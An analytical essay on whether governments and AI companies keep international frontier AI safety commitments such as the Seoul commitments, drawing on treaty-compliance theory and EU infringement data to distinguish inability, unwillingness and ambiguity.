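# Compliance with international frontier AI commitments: telling inability from unwillingness

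## What have states and companies promised about frontier AI, and what counts as failing to keep it?

International frontier AI commitments are public promises by governments and AI companies about the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The current series began at the AI safety summit the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi added to it. Nearly all of these commitments are voluntary, so a party that breaks one usually violates no law or treaty.

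Some parties have not kept their commitments on frontier AI. Scholars of older agreements, such as those on arms control or the environment, ask whether a party that failed to comply was unable to, chose not to, or read the promise differently from everyone else. The answer matters because the remedies differ. Money and training can help a government that has no staff able to test an AI model, but they will do little about a company that has decided testing takes too long. Sorting failures by cause requires knowing what the parties promised, and some promises are much more specific than others.

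### The undertakings, from Bletchley to Dumfries House

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The official text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), identifies particular safety risks in frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models then available. The governments affirmed "the necessity and urgency" of addressing a long list of issues and agreed to identify shared risks and meet again. They set no deadline or measure of success, so it would be hard for a government to break the declaration.

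In the same week, the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies published a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The code came out of the Hiroshima process, a set of talks begun under Japan's G7 presidency. Its eleven actions, which include testing before release and reporting incidents, apply to companies and are voluntary. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) opened a reporting framework for the code, in which companies report on themselves through a common questionnaire and the OECD publishes their answers.

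At the Seoul summit in May 2024, states and companies made separate promises. In the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the European Union affirmed their dedication to international cooperation and dialogue on AI. They added an annex on research cooperation, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). China's government joined neither. On the same day, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). The sixteen included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February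 2025, MLex (2025) reported. The commitments are voluntary, but each company was to publish a safety framework, its policy for measuring and limiting severe risks from its models, before the Paris summit in February 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, welcomed the commitments but said that regulation would have to follow, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

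*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, 2026) describes a shift in the summits' focus from existential risk at Bletchley to the practical impact of AI in New Delhi in February 2026, and the new company pledges fit that account. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and several Indian developers accepted two voluntary pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Fortune (2026) classed them as safety commitments, although neither concerns severe risk. The first is to publish statistics on how people use AI, drawn from anonymised and aggregated data, by the next summit, which is to be held in Switzerland (Hindustan Times, *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*). The second is to evaluate models in a range of languages and cultural settings, but companies need cover only a subset of languages and can choose the tools, benchmarks and systems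 (The Indian Express, *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI*, 2026). Mint's *AI Summit* (2026) presented the two pledges as a step from broad promises towards measurable outcomes. That is fair for the first, which has a deadline and a required publication, though a single table with little data would probably satisfy its wording. Ninety-one countries and international organisations endorsed the states' own New Delhi declaration, which CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes as voluntary and non-binding.

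The newest undertaking is the Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland in September, after which the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, ran confidential talks with the large AI companies and others. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the foundation did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) lists the ten principles. Most express values, such as that prudence at the frontier is common sense, that power brings responsibility, and that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. A few passages are closer to duties. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes one under which developers and deployers share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable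 harms", and Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI* mentions rigorous testing before deployment. The principles mention red lines on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks against critical systems only as matters for a future international agreement.

Press accounts differ on whether the companies signed. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them signatories and says it is unclear whether the principles are binding. According to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), the companies helped draft the principles and agreed to the result, but none has formally signed, and the principles include no enforcement or duty to report. The second account is more specific and fits better with Ditchley's stated aim. A company that ignored the principles would be going back only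 on a statement of values. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, and that agreement could have a different legal status.

In September 2026, six American companies accepted the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which covers internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a means of enforcing it. The administration has since set deadlines of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, and LaCasse found no known penalty for missing them. Because the companies made this promise to a single government, it is not an international commitment, although the same companies have made those too.

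The European Union's AI Act is the nearest comparison for a legally binding commitment. The statute applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is headquartered. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act gives the European Commission power to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that releases a powerful model without assessing its severe risks can therefore break both its Seoul commitments and EU law.

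### The Seoul commitments, duty by duty

The Seoul commitments are the only voluntary text detailed enough for a close reading to establish much about what was promised. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the full wording, which has eight numbered paragraphs.

In paragraph I, companies commit to assessing the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work. It should also consider outside evaluations, again "as appropriate". That phrase occurs four times in the eight paragraphs, and each time the company judges how far the duty goes.

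Each company also sets thresholds (II), the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and checks whether its models have reached them or are getting close. It should explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples. The company chooses the levels itself, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. A closing definition adds one real constraint, that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

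Under paragraph III, on mitigation, companies must explain how they will choose and apply safeguards that keep risk within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Paragraph IV contains the strongest promise in the document. If a model meets or exceeds a threshold, the company follows a process it has set out in advance, and continues developing or deploying the model only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme case, companies undertake "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Because the promise depends on the company's own assessment, a company that skipped the assessment would break it, but one that honestly judged a model safe and turned out to be wrong would not.

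Paragraph V commits companies to keep investing in their ability to do all this, which is in effect an admission that the methods were immature in 2024. Paragraph VI, on internal accountability, commits them to assigning roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources". Under the transparency duties (VII and VIII), companies publish how they are implementing the rest, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They should share more detailed information with trusted actors, including their home governments, and explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in the process. How much a government should expect to receive is an open question. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) gives some idea of the range, listing the dates of a training run, the computing power,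 the make-up of the data, the expected capability level, and the location and energy source of the computing cluster.

A clause near the top of the commitments also allows companies to change their approach as the science develops, provided they tell the public and give their reasons. A company that loosens its framework and publicly explains why may therefore still comply with the letter of the commitments, as long as the loosened framework covers paragraphs I to VIII.

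Outsiders can check only some of these duties. Anyone can see whether a company published a framework by the deadline, whether it contains thresholds and examples, and whether the company gave reasons for later changes. Only insiders can see whether the safety team had enough staff, whether the risk assessment took place before training, or whether managers followed the promised process when a launch was at stake. Nobody can guarantee that risk will stay below a threshold, because the company is estimating the risk and users may find abilities in a model that its developer missed. A missed publication date is therefore good evidence of non-compliance but a poor guide to safety, and a released model can cause serious harm even if its developer broke no promise.

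### Compliance, and three ways to fall short of it

Compliance is behaviour that matches what the commitment requires, whatever the reason for it. For example, a company that has never built a model near its threshold complies with paragraph IV without effort. Compliance is separate from effectiveness, which is whether the agreement solves the problem it was made to address.

Parties can comply fully with a commitment that is too weak to achieve its purpose. Whaling is the classic example. On the usual account, the parties to the International Whaling Convention complied fully with their commission's quotas, and the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. But *Cheaters Sometimes Prosper*, a study of the whaling commission, describes how rival whalers produced irrefutable evidence that the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis's fleet and the Soviet fleet were breaking at least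 some of the rules. The other members mostly declined to act, partly for fear that the Soviet Union would leave and take others with it. The Soviet violations ended only in 1972, when the Soviet Union accepted mutual inspection with Japan. Perfect obedience to an excessive quota would still kill too many whales, but the case also shows that "complied fully" may mean only that the other parties didn't pursue violations. An AI company could similarly comply with a weak commitment by publishing its framework on time but setting thresholds that no foreseeable model will reach.

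A party may fail to keep a commitment because it is unable to, meaning it would comply if it had the money, staff, technology or legal control it lacks. For example, a government may have promised to test frontier models before release, but its institute has no engineers who can run the tests and no legal right to see the models. A party is unwilling if it could comply but chooses not to. A clear example is a company that has a working test suite and a team free to run it, but skips the tests it promised because a rival is launching the same week.

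Ambiguity is different because the parties can reasonably disagree about whether there has been a failure at all. In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025 that covers companies bound by the Seoul commitments, the research organisation METR noted that IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, while Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices. The commitments concern only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company without such a model could argue that it had little to write about. But every company on the list accepted the duty to publish by a set date, and the text makes no exception for those behind the frontier. The stricter reading seems better, but the other is not absurd. A smaller ambiguity concerns the four late joiners. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety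 Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added them on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline, and the text contains no separate date for newcomers.

The three causes can overlap. A company may lack a safety team because it chose not to hire one, and a government may prefer vague wording because it does not intend to do much.

### Why a company's failure can become a state's

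Private companies build most frontier models, so a state that makes a promise about frontier AI is often promising how firms it does not run will behave. International law does not normally treat a private company's acts as acts of the state. But a state can still break its own commitment if it promised to ensure certain conduct and then passed no law to require it, or passed one and did not enforce it.

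A company's actions can rarely put a state in breach of the existing declarations, because in them governments mostly promise to cooperate and talk. A treaty with red lines could change that. Suppose states agreed to prohibit AI that replicates itself, and a company then trained a model that did so. If its home government had no legal power over private training runs, the state's failure would be inability, even if the company had acted deliberately. If the government had the power but didn't use it because it wanted to protect a national champion, the failure would be unwillingness. The company and the state should be assessed separately, because they may have failed for different reasons.

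The Seoul commitments already contain a link of this kind. They say company thresholds should align with international agreements to which the "home government" is a party, meaning the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. This leaves out the country where the computers are located, whose government may be the only one able to inspect or switch off a training run. Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI also accepted the company commitments even though their home government, China's, had stayed out of the Seoul Declaration. If one of them failed to keep the commitments, it would break its own promise but not any promise China made at Seoul.

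## Why do parties break agreements they chose to join?

A party that freely joined an agreement presumably expected to gain from it, so a later breach needs explaining. Treaty scholars offer two main explanations. The management school attributes most failures to ambiguity, weak capacity or delay, and considers help and dialogue the best response. The enforcement school holds that demanding agreements last only if parties would lose more than they gain by breaking them. Both schools grew out of work on treaties between states, mostly on arms, trade and the environment, and nearly all their evidence concerns legally binding rules.

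### The presumption that states comply

*On Compliance*, by the legal scholars Chayes and Chayes (1993), is the best-known statement of the management school. They argue that no one can measure how often states keep their treaties. A statistician would have to decide, for instance, how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for its borders with Turkey and Jordan against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They treat "states usually comply" and "states comply only when it suits them" as starting assumptions, and think a researcher should pick whichever is more useful. They chose the first because they wanted to improve compliance, and the second leads to sanctions, which are costly, hard to organise and rarely used.

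Part of their case is that governments have little time for analysis, so recalculating a treaty's costs and benefits every time it applies would be wasteful. Ministries run on routine, and following a treaty becomes the routine once it is in force. An official who dislikes the treaty will usually argue about what its words mean, because persuading colleagues to violate it openly is much harder.

States also help write the treaties they join. International law does not bind a state without its consent, and a long negotiation gives each affected ministry a chance to object. Before the talks on the 1985 ozone convention, the American position had to satisfy the departments of State, Commerce and Energy, the environmental and space agencies, and several White House offices. By the end, a government has usually settled on a view of its interests that the treaty fits reasonably well. Where violations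 are widespread, Chayes and Chayes suspect that the original bargain was bad.

Their remaining argument is that governments accept a norm of keeping treaties and react strongly when others break it. The example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Without the treaty, a new Soviet defence system would have led to a limited American response, perhaps a similar system. The same system built in violation of the treaty would have done broad, lasting damage to relations between the two countries.

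These arguments make compliance a reasonable default, and Chayes and Chayes claim little more than that. They give only one figure for how rarely the question of deliberate breach arises, and it is weak evidence. The political scientist Robert Keohane found only forty theoretically interesting cases in two hundred years of American foreign relations in which a commitment had become inconvenient and there was a serious question of whether to honour it. The number might be low because states keep difficult promises or because they seldom make them.

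### Ambiguity, capacity and time as defences

If parties rarely breach agreements deliberately, most failures to comply must have other causes. Chayes and Chayes propose ambiguity in the agreement, limited capacity to comply, and the time that change takes.

Ambiguity arises partly because negotiators cannot foresee every case, and partly because they cover up disagreements with wording that each side can read in its own way. More detail doesn't always help, since precise rules create loopholes. World trade rules forbade import quotas, for example, so American trade lawyers invented an arrangement under which Japanese steel producers "volunteered" to limit their sales to the United States. Whether this broke the rules is debatable, and few international bodies have the power to settle such disputes unless both sides agree to let them.

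Capacity matters most where a treaty requires a state to take action. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Cutting sulphur emissions is harder, because power companies and drivers produce the emissions, and the state needs laws, inspectors and technical knowledge to change what they do. Rich states can fall short too. Inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, although both countries presumably had the will and the means to control such exports.

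Time is a separate problem, because even a willing and able state cannot change an industry quickly. Treaties often allow for this by starting with modest demands. The 1985 ozone convention required little beyond cooperation on research. Two years later the parties agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. An observer partway through such a transition might mistake a slow start for a refusal to comply.

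Chayes and Chayes prefer to call these three causes "defences", in the legal sense. A party that raises a defence concedes that its conduct looks like a breach and offers a reason to excuse it. If the other parties accept the reason, there has been no violation, strictly speaking. But every defence depends on good faith. A government's defence is weak if it pleads a lack of inspectors but never tried to hire any, or if it deliberately exploits vague wording.

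A party could use ambiguity in an agreement to find out what others will tolerate, as the Soviet Union may have done under the ABM Treaty. The treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the periphery of the national territory and face outward, so that neither side could use them to guide a nationwide missile defence. The Soviet Union placed several Pechora-type radars as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, which was arguably still the periphery, and the United States did not react. The Soviets then built a much larger radar near Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing northeast across Siberia. Some observers thought that the Pechora sites had been a deliberate probe and that American silence had encouraged the Soviets to go further, though Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that this is speculation about motive.

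The Soviet government defended the Krasnoyarsk radar for years as a space-tracking station, which the treaty would have allowed. The United States kept raising the matter and tied it to progress on future arms agreements, and the Soviets eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. Both schools can explain the outcome. The Soviets gave up their excuse under persistent argument, as the management school would expect, but the United States was also withholding something they wanted.

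American conduct was not always better. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence, and Congress insisted that it follow the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty, which banned tests of ABM "components". The Defense Department set up a legal unit to review each test against detailed internal rules. The unit applied the rules conscientiously and concluded that the tested items were too weak to count as components. But the rules were classified, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and outsiders could not always observe the features that made a test acceptable. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests under the same conditions. An AI company that decides for itself whether a model has crossed its own risk threshold is asking for similar trust, even if its staff are sincere.

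The management school leaves some room for pressure. When the parties to the treaty on trade in endangered species banned commercial trade in ivory, Japan had a legal right to opt out. Other members threatened to hold their next meeting outside Japan, the United States hinted at trade sanctions, and Japan accepted the ban. Chayes and Chayes think that states will make such efforts when one major party's defection could bring down the whole agreement. In ordinary cases they expect treaties to survive a fair amount of non-compliance, just as motorways remain usable when most drivers slightly exceed the speed limit.

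### Why a good record may prove little

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states mostly comply and that enforcement is rare, but disputed what follows from this.

States rarely spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect the parties to violate, so a good compliance record may only show that they picked promises they could keep without enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) illustrate the problem with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the orchestras in her district. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But she did not control for the difficulty of the music, and an orchestra with less time to rehearse will choose easier pieces.

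To control for difficulty, Downs and colleagues use the "depth" of an agreement, meaning how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. A treaty that cuts tariffs from 50 to 40 percent has no depth if the parties were about to make the same cut for their own reasons. Measuring depth therefore requires an estimate of what the state would have done without the agreement, which they admit is crude. They suggest basing it on either the situation at signing or the trend in the years before.

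Several celebrated treaties look shallow by this measure. The SALT II arms agreement, for example, allowed a 40 percent increase in long-range missiles with multiple warheads and fitted both superpowers' existing plans rather well. Other researchers had found that the cuts in the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals were mostly ones that polluters were already prepared to make. Where cooperation deepened over time, as in world trade and European integration, enforcement also became stronger. The World Trade Organization made it much harder for an offending country to block a ruling or the retaliation that follows.

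The evidence is suggestive but has gaps. Some arms treaties from the end of the Cold War required deep cuts with little enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the old military plans are no longer a good guide to what would have happened without a treaty. That is plausible, but it shows how easily a defender of the theory can revise the estimate of a treaty's depth when a case doesn't fit. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They still defend enforcement because governments know how to use it, whereas nobody knows how to change a country's preferences on demand.

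### How much punishment a promise needs

The link between depth and enforcement comes from a repeated game. Two states agree to limit some harmful behaviour, such as tariffs. In each period, a state can keep the agreement or cheat. A state that cheats gains at once, because it benefits from the other's restraint without restraining itself. The other state then stops cooperating for a fixed number of periods, during which the cheat loses the benefits of the agreement.

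The threat deters cheating if the gain is no larger than the losses that follow, after discounting for the fact that they come later. Let G be the one-time gain, L the loss in each period of punishment, T the number of punishment periods and δ (delta) the discount factor, which is the present value of one unit received a period from now. The agreement holds if

G ≤ L × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

Downs and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of roughly 5 percent. Suppose a party gains 15 by cheating and loses 10 in each period of punishment. One period of punishment amounts to a loss of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 today, which is less than 15, so the party still comes out ahead by cheating. A second period adds 0.9025 × 10, or about 9.0, bringing the total to about 18.5, which is enough to deter it. Punishment that never ended would add up to a loss of 190 today, so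 with these numbers no threat of punishment could deter a party that would gain more than that by cheating.

The calculation holds only if the other side always notices cheating. If it notices half the time, the expected loss is halved, and offsetting the same gain of 15 takes four periods of punishment instead of two. Better monitoring can therefore partly replace harsher penalties. But monitoring deters cheating by making a reaction possible, so a party that expects no reaction has little to fear from being caught.

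In the paper's example, both states begin with tariffs of 100 percent and consider cutting them equally. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the agreement. A 5 percent cut needs a punishment lasting two periods. Longer punishments support larger cuts, but even a permanent one supports a cut of at most 37.19 percent. These figures depend on the assumed payoffs, so they shouldn't be used to set the penalty in a real treaty. The general finding that an agreement needs more punishment the more it requires of parties who would prefer to free-ride depends less on those payoffs.

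The punishment has to match the cheating party's gain, but it need not match the harm to the victim or seem fair. Trade partners or other governments can impose it themselves, without a court. Downs and colleagues expect most effective punishment to be decentralised.

The model also implies that punishment is pointless when a party is unable to comply. The condition above assumes that a party can choose between keeping the agreement and breaking it, but this party can only break it. Raising the loss from 10 to 1,000 per period makes it worse off but doesn't change what it does. The penalty may even prolong the failure by using up money the party needed to hire engineers or inspectors. And a cautious government that foresees penalties for things beyond its control has a good reason not to join.

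This holds most clearly in the short run. Over several years, a party can often choose whether to acquire the ability it lacks, and a threat can influence that choice. A government that can't test AI models this year may be able to do so in three years if it starts hiring now. If it still can't test them by then, whether the failure is due to inability or unwillingness depends on what it did in the meantime.

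### Warships and oil tankers

Downs and colleagues give the Washington Naval Treaty, signed in 1922 to limit the fleets of the main naval powers, as an example of a treaty that parties broke on purpose. They consider it the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made, and the one with the most compliance problems. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which were converted from other ships, each came to about 36,000 tons, although the limit for such conversions was 33,000.

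Japan's false tonnage figures for its cruisers are hard to attribute to inability. A navy knows roughly what its ships weigh, and any state that can build a cruiser can build a smaller one. Other parts of the treaty were vague, leaving "naval base" and "fortification" undefined, but vague wording doesn't explain the false figures. Technical assistance would not have helped. Better monitoring might have, since the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, but domestic politics kept it from responding effectively even to those it knew about or suspected.

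Two of the paper's examples are weaker evidence of deliberate cheating. The battleship *Yamato* was 95 percent heavier than Japan had announced, but Japan had left the treaty system by the time it began building the ship in 1937. The American carriers are at least partly a case of ambiguity, because the US Navy justified the extra weight with a clause that allowed up to 3,000 tons of added protection on existing ships. Without these examples, the naval record still includes deliberate cheating on a demanding treaty, but in fewer cases than the paper lists.

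Trade agreements provide more ordinary cases. Few governments claimed to have misunderstood the rules when they subsidised wheat flour or restricted textile imports. They were responding to domestic industries that wanted protection. Downs and colleagues add that political leaders may prefer weak penalties because each expects to want an exception some day, perhaps in a recession. They set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to permit a violation when domestic pressure becomes severe. Enforcement is then weak because the parties are unwilling to make it stronger.

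Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. Compliance was poor because nobody could easily measure what a captain released in mid-ocean. In 1978 governments began to require new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, to keep it from mixing with oil, and nearly all owners complied. Chayes and Chayes describe this as a rule that became easy to monitor. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. The new rule made violations visible and expensive, and we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

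### What violations of European law show

Individual cases can support either school, so a better test would compare many failures under similar rules. The European Union (EU) has the largest set of such failures. Its member states are legally bound to apply thousands of common laws, and the European Commission opens infringement proceedings against those that don't. The Commission first sends a formal notice, then a "reasoned opinion" setting out the legal case, and finally refers the matter to the European Court of Justice.

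*Obstinate and Inefficient* (Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues, 2010) uses more than 6,300 violations to study why some member states break European law more often than others. An earlier version, *Recalcitrance, Inefficiency, and Support for European Integration* (Börzel, Dudziak and colleagues, 2007), gives the period as 1978 to 1999. The researchers tested hypotheses from the enforcement school, the management school and a third approach, which holds that states obey rules they regard as legitimate, first separately and then in combination. In the 2007 version, the combination of enforcement and management explained the pattern best.

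Powerful states broke the law most often, while small countries with efficient bureaucracies complied best. Bureaucratic efficiency also mattered among powerful states. The United Kingdom complied much better than Italy, which had similar political power but a far less efficient administration, and the 2007 version draws the same contrast between Germany and France. The effect of power fits the enforcement school, because powerful states can resist pressure more easily, and the effect of bureaucracy fits the management school, but neither school explains the whole pattern alone.

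Börzel's later book, *Why Noncompliance* (2021), extends the records to more than 13,300 violations between 1978 and March 2019. It defines power as a state's votes in the EU Council, where governments adopt laws, and its contributions to the EU budget, and capacity as a state's resources and how efficiently its bureaucracy uses them. The book measures non-compliance by reasoned opinions, which leaves out violations that the Commission never found or that states corrected early. Börzel cautions that the data show only the visible part of non-compliance, and that its full extent is unknown.

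The book adds politicisation, which is how likely a law's costs are to cause political conflict at home. Denmark and the United Kingdom were among the best compliers even though their citizens distrusted the EU. Börzel argues that their governments could point to this hostility during negotiations and obtain laws that cost them less. If so, part of their good record came from bargaining for easier rules, which is a version of the orchestra problem.

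Violations rose until the early 1990s and then declined, although the EU took in many new members and the number of laws kept growing. Börzel found that the decline did not track improvements in detection or punishment. More of the new laws amended existing ones and so required fewer domestic changes. Compliance may therefore have improved because the promises had become less demanding, which is the reason Downs and colleagues gave for high compliance. The decline may also partly reflect the Commission's choices, since it can bring fewer cases when it is short of staff or when private parties can sue in national courts.

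This evidence does not measure how much ambiguity contributes to failures. The Commission holds informal talks before it sends a formal notice, so many misunderstandings never enter the record. In the remaining cases, governments still often argue that a law does not apply to them or means something else, and the statistics do not show whether those arguments are sincere or just convenient. For the same reason, a link between weak bureaucracies and frequent violations does not establish that inability caused any particular violation. Establishing that requires evidence about the case itself.

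### Combining help and pressure

*Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg, 2002) argued that the two schools' remedies complement each other, although the schools treat them as rivals. In the EU, the same institutions use both. The Commission funds environmental projects and poorer regions, gives new members extra time, and publishes guidance on unclear rules. If a violation continues, the Commission raises the pressure step by step, from private talks to formal proceedings and then a proposed fine.

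Most cases end before the last step. Between 1978 and 2000, the Commission sent 15,577 formal notices to twelve member states. About 38 percent went on to a reasoned opinion, and 11 percent reached the court. From 1997 to 2000 the Commission proposed daily fines in 21 cases, but only one had to be imposed, on Greece over waste dumping in Crete. Tallberg attributes this to the combination of help and pressure. The numbers are consistent with that, but without a comparison group of similar states that faced only one of the two, we can't tell how much each contributed. Some governments would have fixed the problem anyway once someone pointed it out.

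Member states also differ in how they respond to the same procedure. According to Börzel (2012), Portugal tends to settle early, while Italy and Belgium sometimes hold out even after the court has ruled against them twice.

Tallberg also separates the causes more strictly than governments do. A failure counts as a capacity problem only if the central government cannot ensure compliance on its own, for instance because a region controls the relevant legislation. A government that says it is "unable" to act because an industry objects, but still has the power to decide, is acting on a preference. Spain's refusal to carry out EU air pollution laws also counts as a preference, since upgrading the Spanish system would have been expensive. The laws were modelled on German practice, so Germany did not have this difficulty.

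Finland and Italy both broke EU rules because they lacked the legal means to comply on time. When Finland joined the EU in 1995, the self-governing Åland Islands controlled some of the legislation it needed to adopt, and the delays led to hundreds of proceedings. The government then reached an arrangement with the islands, and new proceedings fell from 290 in 1996 to 44 in 1999. Italy's problem lasted longer, because parliament had to approve each measure and governments changed often. Its record improved after it changed the procedure. The proceedings may have hastened these changes, in which case punishment helped even though the failures began as inability.

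A narrower test, a 2018 study of the Gothenburg Protocol, gives the management school less support. The study looked for each of the three causes that Chayes and Chayes had proposed in compliance with this 1999 treaty on air pollution. The treaty's language was clear, the parties had not disagreed about its meaning, and they had had enough time to comply. Statistical analysis found no positive effect of political capacity on compliance, and unexpected social or economic developments explained only a small part of the failures.

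The study does not establish that the remaining failures were deliberate. It covers one treaty with a limited group of parties, and if they were all fairly capable, any effect of capacity would have been hard to detect. The kind of obligation may matter too. Much of the EU record concerns passing laws on time, which an efficient bureaucracy makes easier, whereas emissions also depend on factories, farms and traffic. Still, the result is a reason not to assume weak capacity whenever a party misses a target.

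### How far this carries to AI pledges

The European evidence is about states under binding law, with a regulator that looks for violations and a court that rules on them. The Seoul commitments aren't binding, and no official body looks for violations, receives complaints or rules on breaches, so there is no record of AI violations comparable to the Commission's. The EU's AI Act is closer to the European system for states, but companies might respond to its fines differently from governments.

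The finding about power suggests the hypothesis that an AI company may be able to ignore a promise with few consequences if a government relies on its models, as a large member state can resist the Commission. AI has no equivalent of Council votes to measure this power, and a large company also has more to lose from public attention. The findings on capacity apply less well to AI. Member states with weak bureaucracies could copy what Denmark or the Netherlands already did, whereas some promises about frontier AI may require methods that nobody has yet developed.

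The warning about easy promises applies more strongly to voluntary pledges than to treaties, since companies are free to refuse any pledge that would burden them much. Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a safety framework in 2023, so the 2024 duty to publish one required little of them, though it required more of a company starting from nothing. The promise to halt development of a model that is too dangerous could require all of them to depart much further from what they would otherwise do, because it applies when continuing may be most profitable. Publishing a framework on time is therefore weak evidence that a company would keep its promise to stop.

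Arguments for a general habit of compliance are also somewhat weaker for voluntary pledges, which carry no legal obligation and which companies can accept without the years of internal bargaining that shape a treaty. The efficiency argument is less affected, because a company that has hired evaluators and built testing into its release process may keep testing out of routine, at least until testing makes a deadline hard to meet.

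Punishment could come from customers, employees, investors or governments that respond with regulation. Whether it deters a company from breaking an agreement depends partly on how much the company cares about later losses. If the discount factor is 0.5 instead of 0.95, a loss of 10 in every future period is worth only 10 today, so even endless punishment would not deter a breach that gains 15. A company that believes the next year will decide who leads the industry may give later losses similarly little weight. It might also expect a decisive lead to protect it from punishment altogether. The repeated game does not cover that case, because it assumes that the parties will meet again on the same terms.

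## How can an outsider tell a party that cannot comply from one that will not?

Suppose two governments each promised to test frontier models before release, and neither has tested any. The first tried to hire engineers and failed. The second has engineers but doesn't want to delay a national champion's products. An outsider sees the same failure to test in both cases and will probably hear the same excuse. Penalties can't make the first government comply, so others have reason to spare it and perhaps to send it money. The second government therefore gains by claiming that it lacks engineers too.

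A party's claim that it cannot comply is weak evidence by itself. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a version of this in a model where one side can send the other a message, at no harm to itself, before both act. The message carries no information if well-meaning and hostile senders both want the other side to cooperate. It becomes partly informative if sending it hurts one type of sender even slightly more than the other. In practice, a company that admits it can't test its own models may alarm its customers, but honest and dishonest companies both run that risk, so it does little to tell them apart.

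An assessor therefore has to look at conduct, and the signs below can all mislead.

### What the party discloses

Reporting a failure before anyone discovers it suggests that the party wants to comply, because it gives up the chance of escaping notice. There is some evidence for this from American pollution law. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms that disclosed their own violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance. But a 2008 working paper by Toffel and Short, from the same research, found strong evidence of improvement only among facilities with clean past records.

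Companies can also confess out of self-interest. The US Environmental Protection Agency's policy can reduce or waive certain penalties for violators who report themselves, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*. A company that expects a journalist to expose a violation soon loses little by disclosing it first. The pollution studies measure what firms did after reporting, so a candid report is better evidence of whether a firm is willing to comply now than of why it originally failed to.

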